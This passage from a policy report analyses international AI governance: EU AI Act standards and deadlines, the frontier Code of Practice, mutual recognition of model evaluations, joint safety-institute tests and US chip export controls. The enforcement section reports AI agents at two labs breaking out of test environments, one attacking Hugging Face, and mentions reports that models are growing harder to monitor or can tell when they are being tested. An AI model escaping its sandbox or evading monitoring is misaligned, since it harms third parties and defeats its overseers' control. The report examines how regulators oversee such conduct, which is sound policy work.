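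The ITU reported the outcome to its standardisation advisory group in January 2026. In April, SC 42 met in Singapore, where more than 35 national bodies, about half the membership, considered the draft on testing generative AI. The parent committee met in May, and its published highlights covered the metaverse, 3D printing and brain-inspired chips, but not frontier AI. The American frontier project followed in June, though there is no sign that it grew out of the Seoul summit.

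If the American committee finishes its framework in 2027 and the United States then proposes it to SC 42, the usual three-year process would produce an international standard in 2030. A faster procedure lets a member submit a finished national standard directly for a vote by all national bodies. That could save a year or two, but American experts, many from the companies concerned, would already have written the text.

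## European harmonised standards and the AI Act

The European Union can give a voluntary standard legal force in its own market, and in October 2026 it did so under the AI Act for the first time. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management at companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Frontier models have no such standard, and the European Commission has not asked anyone to write one. The Commission's strong powers over frontier developers come directly from the Act.

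### One requirement, from request to citation

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman. Article 17 of the AI Act follows this pattern. It requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for tasks such as testing the product, managing its risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act does not specify what makes a procedure adequate.

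The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations made up of Europe's national standards bodies, and they had already set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021.

The Commission compared ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, with Article 17 of the AI Act and ruled out adopting it because the two use different concepts of risk and have different aims. Article 17 is meant to ensure that providers comply with the law. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity, and JTC 21 had to write a new standard.

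The drafting took place in a working group led by Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms and receives EU grants. Seven Commission officials had registered as observers on JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They could explain the law and point out problems but could not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's drafts and criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

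After a public enquiry open to anyone, CEN and CENELEC finished the text and the Commission assessed it against a checklist agreed with the two organisations. Among other things, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short, but it cannot rewrite it. On 19 October 2026, three years and five months after the request, the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

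A maker of hiring software that follows EN 18286 will be presumed to meet the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers, and an inspector who doubts this will have to prove otherwise. The company could ignore the standard, but it would then have to make its own case that its procedures are good enough. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but the Act comes close to making them a condition of sale for biometric systems such as facial recognition. A provider of such a system may check it internally only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards or equivalent rules from the Commission. Otherwise, it must bring in an outside examiner.

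The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. A company with sound management processes can still sell a hiring tool that treats some applicants unfairly. The Act covers risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight in separate articles, and the standards for them are still in progress.

### Missed deadlines and a change in the law

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

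That became a legal problem because the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, whether or not the standards were ready. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties only once standards and other support were ready, or on a final date if they were not ready by then. The proposal was part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to cut the burden of digital rules on business, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, sits on JTC 21.

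The Parliament and the member states dropped that link. The final text sets fixed delays instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons for the change. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date.

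| Date | What it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | First deadline for the standards | Missed |
| August 2025 | Revised deadline for the standards | Missed |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | CEN and CENELEC's own target for the delayed standards | A target; one standard cited by late October |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Law, in force |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties | Law, in force |
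| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | Law |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys | Law |

Fixed dates were a better choice than the Commission's version. Under that version, a slow committee could have postponed the law, and some of the companies that send experts to the committee would have gained from the delay. But the new dates are the latest the Commission's proposal allowed, so companies got the full delay at once. Legislators have now moved the dates once because the standards were late, and they could do it again.

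If the standards bodies fail, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### The fast track

In October 2025 the boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to publish the standards by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing those drafts would receive them "for information and final comments". If the public enquiry then went well, the drafts would skip the national bodies' final vote.

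CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the measures as exceptional and temporary. The two organisations point out that the enquiry stays open to everybody and that they consulted the groups representing consumers, workers and small firms. They also had a deadline, because if the standards were late, companies would have faced legal duties with no agreed way of meeting them.

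The fast track changes who decides, though. Under the normal procedure, an expert who thinks a draft is too weak can refuse to agree to it in the working group, and a national body that still objects can vote against it. Under the fast track, the expert can only comment. When the vote is skipped, JTC 21 will address enquiry comments in the next edition. If a trade union or consumer group finds a serious gap during the enquiry, companies may already be using the first edition by the time JTC 21 fixes it.

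The Commission's review is the main protection against gaps in a harmonised standard. The Parliament and the member states can also formally object after the standard is cited in the Official Journal, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. These checks work only if someone outside the committee that wrote the standard understands a long technical document well enough to see what it leaves out.

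### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It said that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It asked for rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which would require disclosure of the minutes, the experts' employers and any consultants' clients.

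The complainant's legal argument starts from two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in a dispute over defective building material, the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In 2024, in a case about toy standards, it ruled that the public's interest in reading the law overrides the standards bodies' wish to keep the texts behind a paywall. The complainant reasoned that if standards are law, citizens should know who wrote them.

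The Commission replied that a draft is not law until the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said that it did not hold information on the experts' employers. Its officials can log in to the committee's online platform, but the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Participants who learn of one another's employers in informal discussions may not reveal them without consent. Commission staff had therefore attended the meetings for years without an official record of who was paying the participants.

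In response to the charge of industry dominance, the Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the complaint, but it is limited. An "independent" may be a consultant with company clients, which is what the complainant wanted disclosed, and a headcount does not show who has the time to write the text. The Commission added, fairly, that the work needs technical people from industry and that companies are the main users of the standards.

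The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, noted that the court had never decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the European Commission (2026) entry in her case register. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she still wanted more openness, though her suggestions do not bind the Commission.

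The dispute would matter more if the Commission ever asked JTC 21 for a standard on frontier models. Only a few companies train these models, and the public would have good reason to ask how many of the people setting the limits worked for those companies.

### The frontier gap

The Act treats a frontier model differently from a high-risk system. A system is high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring or as a safety component of a product. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have a separate chapter. It applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

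The heaviest duties in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

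Developers that follow a harmonised standard would be presumed to meet these duties. Until one exists, the Act lets them rely on a code of practice to show compliance, and a developer that uses neither must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Independent experts drafted the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. In its guidance on standards, the Commission calls the two tools similar but notes that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity.

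The Code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, which follow a model from planning to use.

- **Planning.** The developer writes a safety framework that sets out how it will judge and manage risk, and says who is responsible for what.
- **Assessment.** For each model it examines at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Outside evaluators normally take part.
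- **Decision.** It compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
- **Security.** It protects the weights against theft, at least by criminals and insiders.
- **Reporting.** It gives the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, tells the office about serious incidents, and keeps records.

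The Code's reporting rules are far more specific than the incident channel between the United States and China. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code is weakest on the decision to release a model, because each developer sets its own limit. Two companies could get the same result on a biological weapons test, and one could release its model while the other held back, without either breaking the Code.

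Some commitments are also hard to pin down because parts of them are difficult to inspect. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for risk. Developers must divide this responsibility among four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people in those roles enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The report offers a detailed checklist for the first of these requirements. An inspector can check whether a company has appointed a risk owner and how much computing power that person controls, but culture is much harder to inspect.

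By August 2025, when the duties began, 26 organisations had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, and no leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Developers that did not sign still have the same legal duties if they sell in Europe, but they cannot use the Code as an agreed way to meet them.

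### From the Code to a standard

Under the Act, a harmonised standard is meant to replace the Code of Practice, but by October 2026 the Commission had not issued a standardisation request for general-purpose models. If it issued one in January 2027 and the work went as fast as it did for quality management, the Official Journal would cite the standard in mid-2030. The fast track might shorten this, but the subject is much harder than quality management.

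The Commission's checklist would make the job harder still. It expects reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively, which is hard to achieve with models that can tell when they are being tested. It also says that requirements should concern a product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources, which are the subject of much of the Code. EN 18286 shows that the Commission can cite a standard on how a company organises itself, so this obstacle can probably be overcome.

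There is a case for waiting to write a frontier standard, because the AI Office can first learn from developers' reports what works, and the Code is easier to revise than a standard. A standard would also create a presumption of conformity, which helps the developer more than the regulator. If the standard were weak, the Commission would have to prove that a developer who followed it had still failed to control its risks, whereas without a standard the developer has to explain how it controls them.

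The drawback of waiting is that the Code depends on companies' cooperation and on the AI Office's ability to judge what they report. Several groups, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, raised this in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results, among other things. They are right that this capacity matters more than the legal form of the text.

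### Enforcement and the research exemption

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce risks, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines run up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, which include all the biggest developers. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model.

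The first test arose when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments over the summer. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found these insufficient and formally requested information. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that providers of the most advanced models had received such requests, which covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use.

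In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk's newsletter, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. So as of early December, the Commission had not opened proceedings or accused either company of breaking the law.

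The companies have a serious defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and both break-ins happened during tests. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the break-ins therefore fall outside the Commission's authority. If so, the Commission could not fine a company for the escape itself, however much damage the agent did. A victim might still sue, and prosecutors might use computer-crime law.

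People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also point to its July 2025 guidelines, which treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, so that a developer who later sells the model must have managed its risks from then on. This argument is stronger if the tested model, or a closely related one, was already on sale in Europe, and much weaker if the company never releases the prototype it tested.

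The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether that phrase describes these incidents. An agent that breaks into Hugging Face has reached the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and neither company planned for its agents to attack anyone.

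The legislators sensibly wanted the exemption to let researchers experiment without first going through a regulator. They had in mind products that can do little harm until they are sold, but an agent with internet access can do serious harm before then. If the companies' reading prevails, the EU would have to amend the Act to cover tests of such agents.

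## Mutual recognition of tests and certificates

If Britain, Japan, South Korea and India passed their own testing laws, a frontier developer that had already satisfied the EU's AI Office would have to put the same model through four more evaluations. Mutual recognition already spares makers of radios, medicines and aircraft some of this repetition, but no government has yet agreed to it for frontier models.

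### Results, certificates and rules

"Mutual recognition" can mean that a country accepts another's test reports, certificates or even regulations, and these promises differ greatly in how much control the country gives up. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from an alliance of American and European consumer groups, lists all three among the things governments can agree to accept.

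| What the importing country accepts | Example for a frontier model | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | A British institute's score on a biological weapons test | Whether the score is good enough |
| Certificates | A British body's finding that the model meets EU requirements | What the requirements are |
| Rules as equivalent | Any model that is lawful in Britain is lawful in the EU | Whether to end the arrangement |

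A regulator that accepts a foreign test result has to trust the laboratory. If it accepts a foreign certificate, it also has to trust a foreign body's interpretation of the regulator's own law. If it accepts foreign rules as equivalent, it has to trust foreign legislators, including future ones. The United States and the EU accepted each other's organic food rules as equivalent in 2012, but a mistake there would mostly cost shoppers some money.

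### From the laboratory to the foreign regulator

The existing model is the 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States. It covers telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference, electrical safety, recreational boats, the manufacture of medicines, and medical devices. Each side keeps its own standards and regulations. An American laboratory that checks a radio for the European market applies European requirements, and European regulators accept its findings.

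For that to work, somebody has to vouch for the laboratory at each step.

1. **The laboratory** tests the product.
2. **An accreditation body** examines the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods and confirms that it is competent. Most countries have one national accreditation body, and these bodies also audit each other.
3. **A designating authority**, which is a government body, puts the laboratory forward and must keep auditing it. For American radio laboratories this is NIST.
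4. **The other government** has 60 days to confirm or oppose the choice. It can keep a laboratory off the list by producing documented evidence that the laboratory is not competent.
5. **The foreign regulator** accepts the results. It can still pull a dangerous product from sale at once, provided that it explains itself to the other side within 15 days.

The agreement's best feature is how it handles doubts about a laboratory. A joint committee decides by unanimous consent, which would normally let either side protect its own laboratories, but if the two governments cannot settle a challenge to a listed laboratory within about 20 days, the challenger can insist on suspension. Results from before the suspension stay valid unless a regulator objects on safety or similar grounds. The same rule for AI would leave models on sale after their evaluator was suspended, so regulators would need to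 recheck them.

The 1998 US-EU agreement worked best where the tests were simplest. The US Trade Representative's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* includes decisions to list laboratories for telecommunications and electromagnetic interference. Medicines took far longer. American regulators recognised the last of the EU's national factory inspectorates in July 2019, 21 years after the signing, and only after the two sides had rewritten that part of the agreement. A laboratory can measure whether a radio interferes with other devices, but a factory inspector has to judge whether a company's practices are sound. Evaluating a frontier model involves a good deal of that kind of judgment.

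### One model in five markets

A small example shows what recognition would save and what it would risk. All the figures are assumptions.

- A developer wants to sell one model in five countries, and each country requires an evaluation for dangerous capabilities.
- An evaluation costs €2 million. Reading and checking another country's report costs €100,000.
- Four of the evaluators would each catch a given dangerous flaw 90 per cent of the time. The fifth would catch it 50 per cent of the time.

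Recognition would cut the developer's costs from €10 million for five evaluations to €2.4 million for one evaluation and four reviews. The €7.6 million saving would matter to a small company but hardly at all to one that spends hundreds of millions on training a model. The better arguments for recognition are that very few people can do these evaluations and that using fewer evaluators would mean fewer possible leaks.

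If the model has the flaw, then without recognition the developer has a one in ten chance of getting it past each of the four strong evaluators. With recognition, the developer can take the model to the weak evaluator and have an even chance of selling it in all five countries. The weakest evaluator therefore determines how well all five countries are protected, even if the other four evaluators are excellent and nobody cheats.

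Mutual recognition would also remove repeat testing, which can catch flaws the first evaluator missed. If the five evaluators' mistakes were unrelated, all five would miss the flaw only once in 20,000 times, while a single strong evaluator would miss it once in ten. The real difference is smaller because evaluators use the same public tests and would often miss the same things. A comparison of fees still leaves out this added risk.

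Governments can limit the damage by choosing the evaluator themselves, so that the developer cannot look for a favourable one. Under the 1998 agreement, the EU does not have to accept results from laboratories in a third country just because the United States recognises them, and vice versa.

### Trust in aviation after the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied on each other more than regulators in almost any other industry. The authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies an aircraft design, and foreign authorities usually approve it after a much lighter review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed the same month. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work for the FAA, so European passengers were relying on their checks.

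The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that could push its nose down based on data from a single faulty sensor. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development without making this clear to everyone at the FAA who needed to know. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, and the EU did so a day later, both before the United States. EASA then did not rely on the FAA's review of the repair. It reviewed the design itself, flew its own tests and set its own conditions. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020. EASA and Canada waited until January 2021 and, unlike the FAA, let pilots silence a false stall warning. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

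The transatlantic aviation agreement survived, and EASA still accepts much of the FAA's work, though it now examines the riskiest parts of American designs more closely. This is sensible, since few people think every country should certify every airliner from scratch, and flying had become steadily safer under the old system.

EASA could do its own review of the 737 MAX because it still had the engineers and test pilots. A country that closed its AI evaluation team because it could rely on a foreign one would be unable to do this after an accident. Certification of the 737 MAX also failed at the first stage, where Boeing was checking its own work and foreign regulators could see little of the process. Frontier AI developers do much of their own safety testing too.

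### What exists for AI

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, which appears in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Conformity Assessment Bodies of Third Countries*, allows a foreign body to do the work of an EU notified body if the EU has an agreement with its country and the body meets the Act's requirements or "an equivalent level of compliance". The European Commission's *Article 39* shows that the article is in the chapter on high-risk systems. It could help an American certifier that examines facial recognition software, but it does not help with frontier models, because the Act has no notified bodies for them and does not require a certificate. The AI Office could still treat a British or Japanese institute's results as evidence, but it has no duty to do so.

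In their 2020 digital economy agreement, Australia and Singapore recognised that accepting each other's conformity assessment results can support the digital economy, but neither promised to accept any. Singapore has gone further on smart home devices, accepting Finnish and German cybersecurity labels in return for recognition of its own. Meltzer's idea of mutual recognition for AI audits is still only a proposal. As of early December 2026, no published agreement obliges a government to accept another country's test results, certificates or rules for frontier models.

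Governments have made more progress on mappings, often called crosswalks, which are tables that match the clauses of one framework to those of another. NIST (2023) and Singapore's digital regulator matched NIST's AI risk framework to AI Verify, Singapore's scheme for testing AI systems. For example, the American item on having risk policies in place corresponds to Singaporean items on transparency, safety, security and several other subjects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the criteria of the other. According to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, an announcement by the Singaporean ministry MDDI, it was the first such joint exercise either government had completed with another.

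NIST (2024) later published another mapping, which covers the 67 checks in a guidebook from South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, and NIST (2025) published one for generative AI and AI Verify. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* also lists an American standards committee's mappings to ISO/IEC standards.

A mapping between two frameworks saves a company from writing the same policy twice and helps regulators see where the frameworks have gaps. It does not oblige anyone to accept another country's tests or certificates, and both NIST's framework and AI Verify are voluntary. Two clauses can also have the same wording while one country's test is much harder than the other's. A regulator can find that out only by having two teams run the same test.

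### When two teams test the same model

The AI safety institutes have run three such exercises through their international network, and these are the best available evidence on whether recognition is technically possible. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published exercise by the network.

| Date | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
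| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, general knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tasks | Mainly Singapore and the UK; Japan and Australia repeated one language each |
| July 2025 | Unnamed models acting as agents | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking tasks | Singapore, UK, EU, Australia; France and South Korea ran variations |

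The 2024 pilot is the most useful, because three teams published separate scores for the same model on the same questions. On the school maths test, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported 96.4 per cent from the American team, 94.8 from the British and 89.9 from the Singaporean. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before it was cut off. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

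The teams could not resolve the difference on the reading test in the same way, because no one had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 for the American team, which had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 for the Singapore team and 73.3 for the UK team. If a law had set the pass mark at 80, the model would have passed in one country and failed in the other two.

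With a test for dangerous capabilities, more effort would have the opposite effect. The team that worked hardest to draw out the model's abilities would find the most danger, so a developer would prefer a team that tried less. An evaluator may therefore be weak because it has less time, even if it is neither corrupt nor careless.

Grading caused problems in the February 2025 exercise. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model's grades differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Human reviewers also disagreed with one another. The English and French reviewers saw similar answers about how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, but only the French reviewer thought the details were good enough to act on.

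National law can also change the right answer. The Canadian team noted that the test treated a request to copy *The Waste Land* as misuse, but the request was harmless in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright. Still, Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers, so the reviewers' opinions explain only a minority of the mismatches.

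Japan and Australia independently repeated part of Singapore's work, which is close to what a recognition agreement would need. However, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no figure for how much their results differed.

Agents proved harder to grade. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2025 exercise on fraud and data leaks, AI judges disagreed with humans in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. On the hacking tasks, 13 to 40 per cent of failures showed signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files. One task's instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

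These errors mostly make a model look safer than it is, since a lenient judge overlooks bad behaviour and a broken environment hides what the model can do. Other countries that accepted those results would have accepted the errors too. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made little difference to its success. Raising the randomness of its output hurt one of the two models, although Seah and colleagues name different models in different parts of the report.

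Recognition of results therefore looks feasible for narrow tests if governments agree beforehand on the code, instructions and limits, and then exchange full logs. The network has started on the common method. *Best Practice* (2026), published under the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to use the same scoring when they compare models and to check AI graders against human judgment. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or how to interpret results. A regulator deciding whether to allow a frontier model on the market would need most of these.

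The network's exercises used models that were already public or that it did not name. The closest thing to joint work on new frontier models before release came from the American and British institutes, which published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* in late 2024. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results are for* (2024) reported that they ran "separate but complementary tests" on the Claude model. This divided the work efficiently, but neither team was fully checking the other's results. In June 2026 Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) reported a joint evaluation of whether agents leak sensitive data in ordinary use, which built on the network's last exercise.

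Only some institutes could currently check a foreign result. Adan and colleagues coded what each of the network's ten members did and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, and Canada translated and analysed several languages, but neither is recorded as running a model in any of the three exercises. They may have chosen not to, but a country that doesn't run models would have to take other countries' results on trust. Singapore's low maths score was noticed because two other teams had run the same test.

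## Export controls on chips and model weights

In June 2026 the United States used an export control to make Anthropic switch off its two newest models. It lifted the control less than three weeks later, after the company promised to look for security risks and report malicious use. No government had previously used a trade rule to put such direct pressure on a frontier developer. Most export controls on AI are meant instead to keep advanced chips away from China. One broad American rule did attach security duties to chips and model weights, but the Trump administration withdrew it two days before companies had to comply.

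### One chip, from Taiwan to China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American export licensing system, which covers Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running advanced models.

1. BIS keeps a control list of goods, software and technology that need a licence for certain destinations. It ranks chips by a score, which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Any chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Some weaker chips need one too, if they pack a lot of computing into each square millimetre.
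2. The exporter checks the buyer. A data centre in Malaysia needs a licence as well if its owner has its headquarters in China. Exporters also need a licence to supply anyone on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List, or anyone they know will use the chips for weapons of mass destruction or certain foreign military intelligence work.
3. The exporter applies to BIS, which consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. They used to refuse H200s for China as a matter of course. Since January 2026 they have judged each application separately, subject to security conditions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's performance, for example, and the buyer must show that it can keep unauthorised users off the chips.
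4. The chips travel from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff, and only then to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government taxes the import instead.
5. After delivery, American officials may visit the buyer to see whether the chips are where they should be. In China they need the cooperation of the Chinese commerce ministry.

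Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the H200, uses all three, as does nearly every other maker of advanced chips. The United States can therefore forbid a Taiwanese factory from making an advanced chip for a Chinese designer, although neither company is American, while summit declarations have no comparable means of enforcement.

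A fixed performance threshold is easy to check but also easy to design around. Nvidia built a chip for China, the H20, with a performance score of about 2,370, just below a threshold of 2,400. In April 2025 BIS required a licence for it anyway.

### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes its three parts: a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, a scheme for approved data centre operators, and new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Exceptions to the licence requirement divided countries into three groups.

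| Destination | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | No cap for companies based there | No individual licence for companies based there |
| Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Mexico | About 50,000 H100-class chips per country for 2025–2027, with more for approved operators | Licence required, and BIS would normally refuse it |
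| China, Russia and about 20 others, mostly under American arms embargoes | Licence required, and BIS would normally refuse it | Licence required, and BIS would normally refuse it |

The H100 is the H200's predecessor and has the same computing speed. Orders of up to about 1,700 such chips did not count towards a country's cap, so a university could still buy what it needed.

A company that wanted to build large data centres in the middle group of countries had to become an approved operator. It had to meet the American government's cybersecurity standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, guard its buildings, vet its staff and report regularly to BIS. An operator from the United States or an allied country also had to keep at least 75 per cent of its advanced computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any other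 single country. BIS (2025) gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to meet some of the security requirements for operators.

The weights control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer running 25,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed would reach that total in about four months. BIS left out published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, since a thief would gain little from stealing them.

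The new control also affected cloud companies, because a foreign customer could rent American chips to train a model, and exporting the weights could require a licence. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to ask customers whether they intended to export the model, and to apply for a licence if necessary, because a provider could otherwise be liable for helping to break the rules.

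This design was a stronger way to enforce a safety commitment than anything in a trade agreement or trade council. The security duties were specific, operators had to report on their compliance, and an operator that failed could lose its supply of chips that it could not buy elsewhere. For weights stored abroad, the duties also addressed RAND's warning that developers were not on course to protect their weights adequately. But the duties covered only theft and diversion, so a developer could have complied in full without testing whether its model would help somebody build a biological weapon.

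### Withdrawal, guidance and the Gulf deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. According to the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the new administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation".

Allies also disliked the rule. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 favoured countries, so it would have treated Poland and Germany differently inside a single market. Ranking friendly countries gives the lower-ranked ones a reason to look for other suppliers.

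Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) noted that BIS promised a replacement without saying when it would come or what it would contain. Meanwhile, BIS issued three guidance documents warning companies about using certain Huawei chips, about supplying chips to train AI models for Chinese military or intelligence users, and about signs that a customer might divert chips. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that the training guidance rests on existing "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for almost any item if the exporter knows of a forbidden use. This left sellers to check for forbidden uses themselves, where the rule had relied on government caps. The guidance did not replace the weights control or the security standards for operators.

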